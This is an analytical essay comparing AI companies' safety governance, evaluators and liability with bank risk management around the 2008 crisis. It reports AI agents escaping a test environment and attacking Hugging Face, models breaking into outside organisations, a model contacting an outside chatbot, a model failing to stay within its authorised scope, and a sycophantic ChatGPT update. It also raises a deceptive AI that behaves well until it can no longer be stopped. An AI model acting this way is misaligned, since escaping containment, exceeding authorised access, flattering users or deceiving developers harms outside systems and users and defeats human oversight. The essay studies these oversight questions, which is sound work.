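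Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied on internal councils to approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability, but it gave little detail on what would happen if a council and a product team disagreed. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) notes that financial firms make one person responsible for each type of risk, which AI developers did not usually do. xAI said in a February 2025 draft policy that it intended to appoint such people.

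At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive takes part in the decision and the board supervises him. This is closer to the banks where the chief risk officer reported to the chief executive than to those where the officer reported to the board. The latter did better in the crisis.

AI companies can also change their own limits. OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026. Lehman similarly raised its risk limit three times in a year. The AI companies at least published their changes, so outsiders could object.

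Pay is another possible weakness, because AI companies generally give safety staff shares, as they do other employees. Suppose a safety officer owns $10 million of shares and is considering a delay that would cut the share price by 10 percent, costing him $1 million. A disaster that halved the price would cost him $5 million. If he thought only about money, he would recommend the delay only if it lowered the chance of the disaster by more than 20 percentage points. The public would want the delay for a much smaller reduction. Paying him a high salary and no shares would give him rank without this bias, but developers publish too little about safety officers' pay for outsiders to judge how common that is.

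### The break-up of OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and the researcher Jan Leike.

Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company moved the remaining members into other research groups, which it described as a way to spread safety work more widely.

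Leike's departure looks like several of the bank cases, but he complained mainly about resources for long-term research. He did not claim that OpenAI had released a particular model against his advice. A bank risk manager needs access to the bank's records and executives who will listen, while a safety researcher also needs expensive computers that other teams want for products. A developer can therefore weaken its safety team by giving it too little computing power, without overruling anyone.

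Within two weeks of Leike's resignation, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. In September 2024 it removed Altman and made the committee independent of management. Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar research. OpenAI lost other safety staff too, and in October 2024 it closed a team that advised on readiness for more powerful AI, as the team's head was leaving.

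An earlier episode raises doubts about how much a board can do. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then included Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to remove him, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many employees had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that his dismissal put at risk. The board did not present the dismissal as a dispute over a dangerous model, but a committee that halted a valuable release might meet the same resistance.

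### A launch that testers doubted

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged some of their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it within days. In May OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests and trials with a small group of users looked good, and the company launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

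This is a clear case of a company overruling people who doubted a model, although the testers had a vague worry rather than a finding of serious danger. As risk managers usually do, they had only an impression to set against the product team's measured results. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such impressions block a launch even when the numbers looked good. If it has kept that promise, it learned more from a minor failure than most banks did.

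### What made developers stop in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. This was the first of several incidents that led to a series of stops at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Decision | What prompted it | Already public? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
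| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking ability | Yes | The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training environments, August | Its models had broken into three organisations | Yes | The training pause lasted several weeks |
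| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A model in training had reached an outside chatbot | Apparently not | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

These stops are strong evidence against the comparison with Lehman, which raised its risk limits when it exceeded them. Training frontier models is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so the people at both companies who wanted to stop clearly had some influence.

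It is harder to tell whether that influence came from the safety staff's own authority or from the publicity. Just after a scandal, a company that acts on every serious warning from its safety staff looks the same as one that acts only when a scandal forces it to. To tell them apart, an outsider needs a case in which the company stopped for a reason that nobody outside knew about yet.

The August pauses fail this test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for the company's slowdown. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic announced its measures a month after disclosing its models' break-ins.

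The September pause is better evidence. OpenAI says the contact with the chatbot was caught by its monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The incident did little harm, but OpenAI still stopped all training of its most capable models, not just the affected run. That resembles Goldman's response to ten days of small losses. However, OpenAI was still facing publicity. It had just disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and the Associated Press linked the pause to those incidents rather than to the chatbot contact.

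The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to passing. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, and the model had caused no known harm outside the company. But OpenAI has not explained who made the decision or whether anyone senior disagreed. The company was also under unusual scrutiny, and another break-in by a newly released model would have been very damaging. The shelving is good evidence that safety tests could stop a launch in September 2026, but weaker evidence that they could have done so in a more ordinary year.

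The second pause also casts doubt on the first. After July, OpenAI cut many of the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI later set AI agents to attack those connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI had therefore restarted training in August with these weaknesses still in place. Perhaps its safety staff didn't know about them, which would resemble UBS's failure, or perhaps they knew and were overruled, which would resemble Lehman's.

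California's attorney general thinks OpenAI is more like Lehman. The state sued the company in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents came before July, they were the kind of small losses that should have prompted a closer look.

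No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. The case may matter most for the documents it reveals, since the public learned what had happened inside the banks from lawsuits and official inquiries.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at about the time it restarted training in October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3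 AI safety researchers*. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

OpenAI denied this. It said the three had broken its procedures for handling sensitive information, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also referred to a breach of trust beyond this, and that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

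Outsiders can't tell who is right, since the researchers have reason to present themselves as whistleblowers and OpenAI has reason to call the matter one of confidentiality. A company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who leak them. But whatever the motive, the firings could weaken OpenAI's safety work. Balesni said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. If so, the company's directors may hear fewer warnings without knowing what they missed.

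Some evidence in the dispute also favours OpenAI. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the researchers say that, before the firings, they could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. They also say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Few of the bank risk managers who objected had that kind of access.

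The OpenAI cases differ from the banks in how quickly staff went public. Paul Moore's warnings about HBOS became public more than four years after he lost his job, when the bank had already failed. The three OpenAI researchers published their letter within about a week of being fired, and lawmakers took notice of the firings. Leike's resignation probably also hastened the creation of a board committee. AI safety researchers have a large public audience and rival companies want to hire them, so a threat to leave can give them influence beyond their formal authority.

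Resigning gives safety staff only limited influence. Each person can do it only once, and it removes someone who was arguing for caution from the company's decisions. A researcher bound by confidentiality may also be unable to publish the evidence that would convince people. If many cautious people leave, the remaining staff will be more optimistic on average.

### Who checks the people who build the safeguards

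Banks and other large companies often divide the work of controlling risk into three lines of defence. The people who run a business are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance form the second line, which advises and challenges the first line. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the first of two papers on the idea by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, applies it to AI companies.

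At AI developers, the first two lines of defense often overlap. The same researchers may train a model not to deceive people, design the tests for deception, and advise on whether the model is safe to release. They understand the model far better than UBS's risk controllers understood CDOs, but they are evaluating their own work, so a flaw in their thinking can affect both the safeguard and the test. Goldman avoided a similar problem by having staff outside the trading desks check how traders valued their holdings.

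Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies need the third line, internal audit, partly for this reason. Auditors could tell the board whether staff follow the safety policy, whether tests are adequate, and whether executives leave bad results out of their reports. Lehman's directors would have benefited from such a warning about the bank's stress tests. Schuett also accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if auditors can recognise bad practices.

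In a 2013 report, the British parliamentary commission that investigated HBOS wrote that banks' three lines of defence (business units, risk and compliance staff, and internal audit) had failed to prevent earlier breakdowns. This was partly because banks had blurred the lines and partly because the people who earned revenue had higher status than those who checked them. Adding a third line would do little at an AI company where product teams have higher status than the staff who check their work.

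In July 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored five developers on how well they managed risk and rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic came first with 35 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, Meta with 22, Google DeepMind with 20 and xAI with 18. These scores predate the 2026 pauses and most of the new controls. They also rely heavily on what companies publish, so they could miss good practices that a company has not written down, or give it credit for written rules that it ignores, as Lehman ignored its risk limit.

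### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators previously tested mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident in July, because it arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch training, read internal records and talk to staff. METR had tried a partial version of this a few months before the incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

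In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in keeping that promise. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

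OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks there. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no evaluator can read the company's internal chat. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

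Apollo also cannot publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can reveal the refusal. For example, if an employee told an evaluator that a manager had ignored a failed test, Apollo would need a record of the test or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing this. Much of what is known about Lehman and Citigroup came from employees' emails and testimony, and this rule would make that kind of evidence harder to use.

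Anthropic and OpenAI had sought more control over what evaluators published than they ended up with. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

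Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. But its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms with significant other business at an AI company should not evaluate it. Moore made the same objection when HBOS asked its own auditor to investigate his claims.

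Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, an executive at a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He is probably right that six people will miss a lot. But the SEC knew in October 2007 that Lehman was over its risk limit and did nothing, so more staff would not have helped in that case.

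Evaluators could face the reverse problem of wanting to act but lacking the power. The terms announced so far mainly cover what they can see and say. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. The first serious test of their influence will come when an evaluator publishes a finding that should delay a profitable model.

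### The White House accord and the Illinois law

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to set up internal controls, use an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The article also reports that critics compare letting AI companies write their own rules to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

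The accord has already had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its agreements with the four evaluators supported its commitments under the accord. The bank data also give some support to the promise of a board committee, because banks with better oversight by such committees had lower tail risk in the crisis. But a company can create a committee that seldom meets, just as a bank could appoint a chief risk officer and ignore her.

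Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers. A company cannot drop a legal duty, as it could a promise, when a rival gets ahead or public attention moves on. The law also gives auditors a mandate that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Its effect still depends on how independent the auditors are and how the regulator responds to a bad report. Lehman's risk function was not independent, even though an SEC rule required it to be.

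## Who bears the loss, and whether a failure can be repaired

Audits and safety laws are meant to make companies careful before anything goes wrong. Companies also take care because they expect to pay for the damage they cause. Before 2008, a bank's owners could expect to pay for only part of that damage, and the owners of an AI company can expect the same today.

### How owners pass losses on

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they invested, but creditors can't take their houses or savings to cover the company's remaining debts. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded with $3 of its owners' money and $97 of borrowing. If the assets lose $10 in value, the owners lose $3 and the lenders lose $7, unless taxpayers cover the lenders' loss.

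This makes some bad bets attractive. Suppose the bank can make a bet with a 90 percent chance of gaining $1 and a 10 percent chance of losing $10. On average, the bet loses 10 cents, but the owners gain 60 cents because they collect the dollar when it works and lose only $3 when it fails.

Lenders who understood the bet would charge an extra 70 cents in interest on average, because they would lose $7 one time in ten. That would turn the owners' gain of 60 cents into a loss of 10 cents. But if the lenders expect the government to rescue them, they have no reason to charge the extra interest. The owners then keep their gain, and taxpayers lose 70 cents on average.

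This can happen even when bankers aren't counting on a rescue. A sincerely optimistic banker who never thinks about bailouts still borrows at whatever rate lenders offer, and a low rate seems to confirm that his bank is safe.

### What the expected rescue was worth

*Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) measured this subsidy using put options. A put pays out if a share falls below a set price, so it works as insurance against a crash. An investor could insure American financial shares by buying a put on each company or a single put on an index of all of them. The separate puts cost more because they also pay out when one company collapses alone. But when all the companies' shares fall together, as they did in 2008, the two kinds of insurance give nearly the same protection, so their prices should move closer.

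Between 2003 and 2007, insuring banks with separate puts never cost more than 3.3 cents extra per dollar insured, compared with a single put on the sector index. In March 2009 it cost 12.4 cents extra, or 69 percent more than the index put. The researchers' explanation is that investors expected the government to stop the whole sector from collapsing, but not necessarily to save any particular bank, so insurance against a sector-wide crash was worth less to them.

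Two further results support this. The gap widened by an average of 31 percent in the five days after government announcements that made a rescue more likely, and narrowed by 38 percent after announcements that made one less likely. No such gap opened when technology shares crashed about as badly between 2000 and 2002.

Kelly and colleagues estimated the subsidy by using a model of share prices to compare the cost of insuring the sector with and without a rescue. Insurance would have cost 26.6 cents per dollar without a rescue and cost 7.2 cents with one, a discount of 73 percent. The discount was worth an average of $282 billion to shareholders, or 16.4 percent of the sector's market value.

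The researchers call these estimates coarse. According to their model, investors believed the government would not let the sector's shares fall by more than 36 percent in a year, but the shares fell much further in the year to March 2009. The gap was also small before 2007, so there is little sign that shareholders were counting on a rescue during the boom. Perhaps they thought a crash so unlikely that protection against one was worth almost nothing. Lenders may still have been counting on a rescue, since governments usually protect them first.

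### What an AI developer could not pay for

Limited liability works the same way for AI developers. At $74 a share, Anthropic would be worth about $1.3 trillion. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the company's entire value would cover about 130,000 deaths. If someone used its model to kill a million people, Anthropic could pay for at most about an eighth of the harm, and probably much less, because most of its value depends on future profits that such a disaster would put in doubt.

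The victims would also be in a worse position than a bank's lenders, who chose to lend and could charge for the risk. A stranger who might die in an attack has no contract with the developer and is not paid for the risk. A law could require developers to buy insurance, which would make them pay for the risk in advance. But insurers have limited money too, and they would have to set a price for an event that has never happened.

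A government can rescue a bank by replacing the money it has lost, but nobody could reverse human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. AI builders therefore cannot count on a bailout from these outcomes, which removes one reason to be reckless about them.

### Whether sharing the danger makes builders careful

Banks whose chief executives had the most money at stake did no better in the 2008 crisis than other banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no statistically significant difference in this pattern at the 54 banks in their sample that received government rescue money. This makes it harder to hope that AI builders will be careful because an extinction would kill them too.

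The bank chiefs apparently did not see the danger, whereas some AI leaders openly warn about it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers a reason why even people who see the danger might continue. In its mathematical model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Each company divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. Once the market passes a certain size, the companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

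Suppose five companies are racing, and there is a 20 percent chance that the winner will cause a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 10 points. If there is one, every company loses 100 points, whether or not it took part in the race.

| | Company's average result |
|---|---|
| All five companies stop | 0 |
| It races along with the others | −18.4 |
| It stops and the other four continue | −20 |

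Each company would be far better off if they all stopped, but slightly worse off if it stopped alone. It loses an average of 20 points from the possible catastrophe whether it stops alone or continues, so that loss does not affect its choice. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says the companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

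Sharing the danger makes a company careful only if it thinks its own choice changes the risk. In the example, a company would stop if it believed that doing so would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.6 percentage points. AI leaders who think stopping would make the world more dangerous have no such reason to stop, however much they fear dying.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a model in which dividing the same resources among more companies leads them to spend more on speed and makes disaster more likely. Nobody has tested the model on real AI developers, but it shows that leaders can sincerely dread a catastrophe, judge its odds correctly, and still race towards it.

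### How much safety would be worth buying

A company that considers only its own losses will also spend too little on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what society should spend. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

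Jones works out the best yearly spending on safety over a period before the danger arrives. When the amounts are fairly small, his answer is roughly

share of GDP to spend = value of the risk that money could remove − 1 / (effectiveness × years)

Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone in ten years' time. Jones values the life that an average person would have left by then at about 120 years of income, so removing the whole risk would be worth 0.6 years of income. If money can remove only half of the risk, that falls to 0.3. Suppose spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, so effectiveness is 0.5. Over ten years, the formula subtracts 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 0.2, which leaves 0.1, or spending of about 10 percent of GDP every year. Jones's exact calculation gives 8.3 percent, and 15.8 percent if the starting risk is 1 percent.

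These sums are very large, and they assume no concern for future generations. Nobody knows how much risk a given amount of safety spending would remove, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third or so, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

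Jones also assumes that companies will develop AI, so his spending estimate is not an argument for stopping. In an earlier paper on whether to develop AI at all, he found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if it also helped people live longer.

A safety measure can be worth far more to the public than to the company that would pay for it. Suppose a measure would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At Jones's value of a life, this is worth $10,000 to each person, or about $3.4 trillion to the American population. A company with 5,000 staff and a market value of $1.3 trillion would gain about $50 million from protecting its staff and $1.3 billion from protecting its business. If it considered only those gains, it would refuse to pay $2 billion for the measure, even though the country would gain over a thousand times that amount. Its leaders might pay anyway because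 they care about other people, but everyone's safety would then depend on their conscience.

One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggests taxing the chips used to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. All developers would pay the tax at once, so no company would fall behind by paying it.

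### What governments changed after the bank crisis

After 2008, governments required banks to get more of their funding from their owners, and they put large banks through regular stress tests. Many also made banks delay paying part of their bonuses so that the banks could cancel or reclaim the money. Regulators pressed banks to give their risk officers more seniority and access to the board.

The higher capital requirements made the clearest difference. Common equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, rose at the largest American banks from about 5 percent of risk-adjusted assets in early 2009 to more than 12 percent a decade later. If the bank in the first example had $8 of its owners' money instead of $3, it would pass on $2 of its $10 loss instead of $7.

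It is harder to show that this made banks safe. They kept lending through the 2020 recession, but governments were also heavily supporting their borrowers. In 2016 the economists Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers found little sign in market prices that large banks had become much safer. But market prices before 2008, when hardly anyone expected a crash, may have made the banks look safer than they were.

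JPMorgan Chase soon repeated mistakes that had ruined other banks. It ignored its own risk limits, as Lehman had, and measured its risk badly, as UBS had. In 2012 a unit that invested the bank's spare cash lost about $6.2 billion on bets about whether companies would repay their debts. A US Senate subcommittee found that the unit had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. In January the unit had started using a new VaR model that roughly halved its reported risk, and the bank later found a spreadsheet error in the model.

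But the loss never put JPMorgan in danger of failing, because the bank made a record profit of about $21 billion that year. It also took back about two years' pay from some of the managers responsible. Banks could now punish people for a loss after paying them, but that threat had not stopped these managers from making the bets.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds backed by the US government. These bonds were almost certain to be repaid, but they lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds SVB planned to hold until repayment had lost about $15 billion in value, almost as much as its owners' entire stake. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its reported profits.

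When SVB's model showed that higher interest rates would hurt the bank, managers changed the model's assumptions. The Federal Reserve later said its supervisors had found problems at SVB but had not forced it to fix them quickly enough. INSEAD Knowledge notes that SVB was also too small to receive the strictest scrutiny. Stricter stress tests might not have helped, because the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero.

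SVB also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and the new one arrived only about two months before the bank failed. The vacancy was probably more a sign of the bank's attitude to risk than the cause of its failure, since SVB had bought many of the bonds while the previous officer was still in the job.

Customers withdrew $42 billion from SVB in a single day. According to RMA's *Rising to the Risks of a Changed Industry*, the previous record was $16.7 billion over ten days, at Washington Mutual in 2008. The government then guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit. The guarantee helped contain the panic, but it also gave large depositors elsewhere less reason to worry about how their own banks were run.

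RMA, a trade association for risk managers, surveyed 177 senior risk officers in 2024, and 46 percent said they had become more involved in setting strategy because of the 2023 bank failures. The officers were judging their own influence, and many chief risk officers in 2006 might also have described themselves as influential.

The reforms seem to have done more to help banks survive mistakes than to prevent them. That is an achievement in banking, where the survivors can try again, but a similar approach to advanced AI would be little help with a mistake that nobody survived.

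### Whether smaller accidents can teach enough

Regulators were still there after the 2008 crisis and could learn from it by reading Lehman's emails and counting UBS's losses. They could also learn from an AI disaster that killed thousands of people. After human extinction, nobody would be left to learn, and after a permanent loss of control over AI, people might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to fix it. For these two outcomes, developers can learn only from less severe accidents.

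People can learn from a small accident if it has the same cause as the disaster they fear. The 2026 incidents partly meet this condition, because a loss of control might well begin with AI agents escaping from a test environment. But an AI system capable of deceiving its developers might behave well until they could no longer stop it, in which case there would be no smaller accident to learn from. Similarly, the super-senior tranche in the opening example lost nothing until shortly before it became worthless.

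Companies also have to act on what they learn. The banks that lost most in the turmoil of 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions any faster than others. OpenAI and Anthropic did better in 2026, when they stopped some of their work and tightened their controls. But competition can keep companies from acting on a warning. If an accident convinced the five companies in the earlier example that the chance of catastrophe was 40 percent instead of 20, each would expect to lose 38.8 points by racing and 40 by stopping alone, so they would all keep racing. The accident would help only if it persuaded them to stop together or led a government to make them stop.

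### A proposal to give AI bank-style buffers

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (July 2026) proposed AI rules adapted from those introduced for banks after 2008. Macro-prudential rules deal with dangers that build up across a whole industry and that checking one company at a time may miss. The proposal covers AI models that developers use inside their own companies, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

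Every model would receive three scores. The table shows them for a hypothetical model that does research inside a large AI company. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Score | What it measures | Example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | How much damage the model could do | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | How thoroughly people have tried to make it misbehave | 588 hours | At least 1,000 |
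| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently it behaves safely under pressure | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The damage score multiplies the computing power used to train the model by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from zero to one:

damage score = computing power × autonomy × reach

In this example, the model took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. Multiplying that by the best estimates of its autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier. But the company has not fully disclosed what the model can do, so the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. That doubles the score and puts the model in the strictest tier. Incomplete disclosure therefore counts against the company, whereas the banks' incomplete reports made them look safer.

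The testing score gives less weight to testers who work for the developer or have limited access to the model, so the example's 1,680 hours of testing count as 588. Because the model has failed on all three scores, the company would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from changing software that other systems use, and pay for an independent evaluation. The company could not give more people access to the model in the meantime.

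Calling these controls a "buffer" makes them sound more like bank capital than they are. Capital absorbs losses after they happen. The controls can make a disaster less likely, but if they fail, there is no reserve to cover the damage. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in an emergency.

The damage score could also miss important dangers. A model in an isolated test environment scores close to zero because it has very little reach on paper, yet OpenAI's agents were in such an environment before they attacked Hugging Face. Mehta would set a minimum reach for capable models. With a minimum of 0.02, however, even a fully autonomous version of the example model would score only 6 × 10²⁴, about an eighth of the threshold for the strictest tier. The regulator would raise the score if the model's reach grew, but that might be too late if the model had already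 escaped.

Another problem is that the proposal measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous AI system so far. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores would not change. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, but this could hide the shared build-up that the proposal is meant to detect. A separate index of how fast the industry is advancing, which also uses results from dangerous-capability tests, would have to detect that build-up.

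Companies could also manipulate the scores. Banks chose convenient assumptions for their own models to make their assets look less risky, so regulators agreed on a limit. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-adjusted assets at $100 billion, the bank cannot use its own model to report less than $72.5 billion. The proposal includes similar standard scoring rules and outside audits, but an auditor can check a bank's loans against its accounts and has no comparable way to check whether an AI model's autonomy score of 0.7 is accurate.

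Mehta accepts that the scores could give false assurance, and wants to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them. He also says markets price a bank's risk continuously but not an AI company's. That is less true now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, but a share price can reflect only the harm that shareholders would have to pay for.

The other half of the proposal is more promising because it depends less on these scores. Companies and outside researchers would report dangerous findings to a government office, which would pass them to expert groups with plans already prepared. If the same method of bypassing safeguards worked on two companies' models, the office could warn the rest. The scheme would start as a voluntary trial because neither of the American agencies Mehta suggests can require such reports. Anthropic's models first broke into outside systems in April 2026, three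 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Anthropic had immediately noticed and then reported the break-ins, OpenAI might have checked its own test environments in time.
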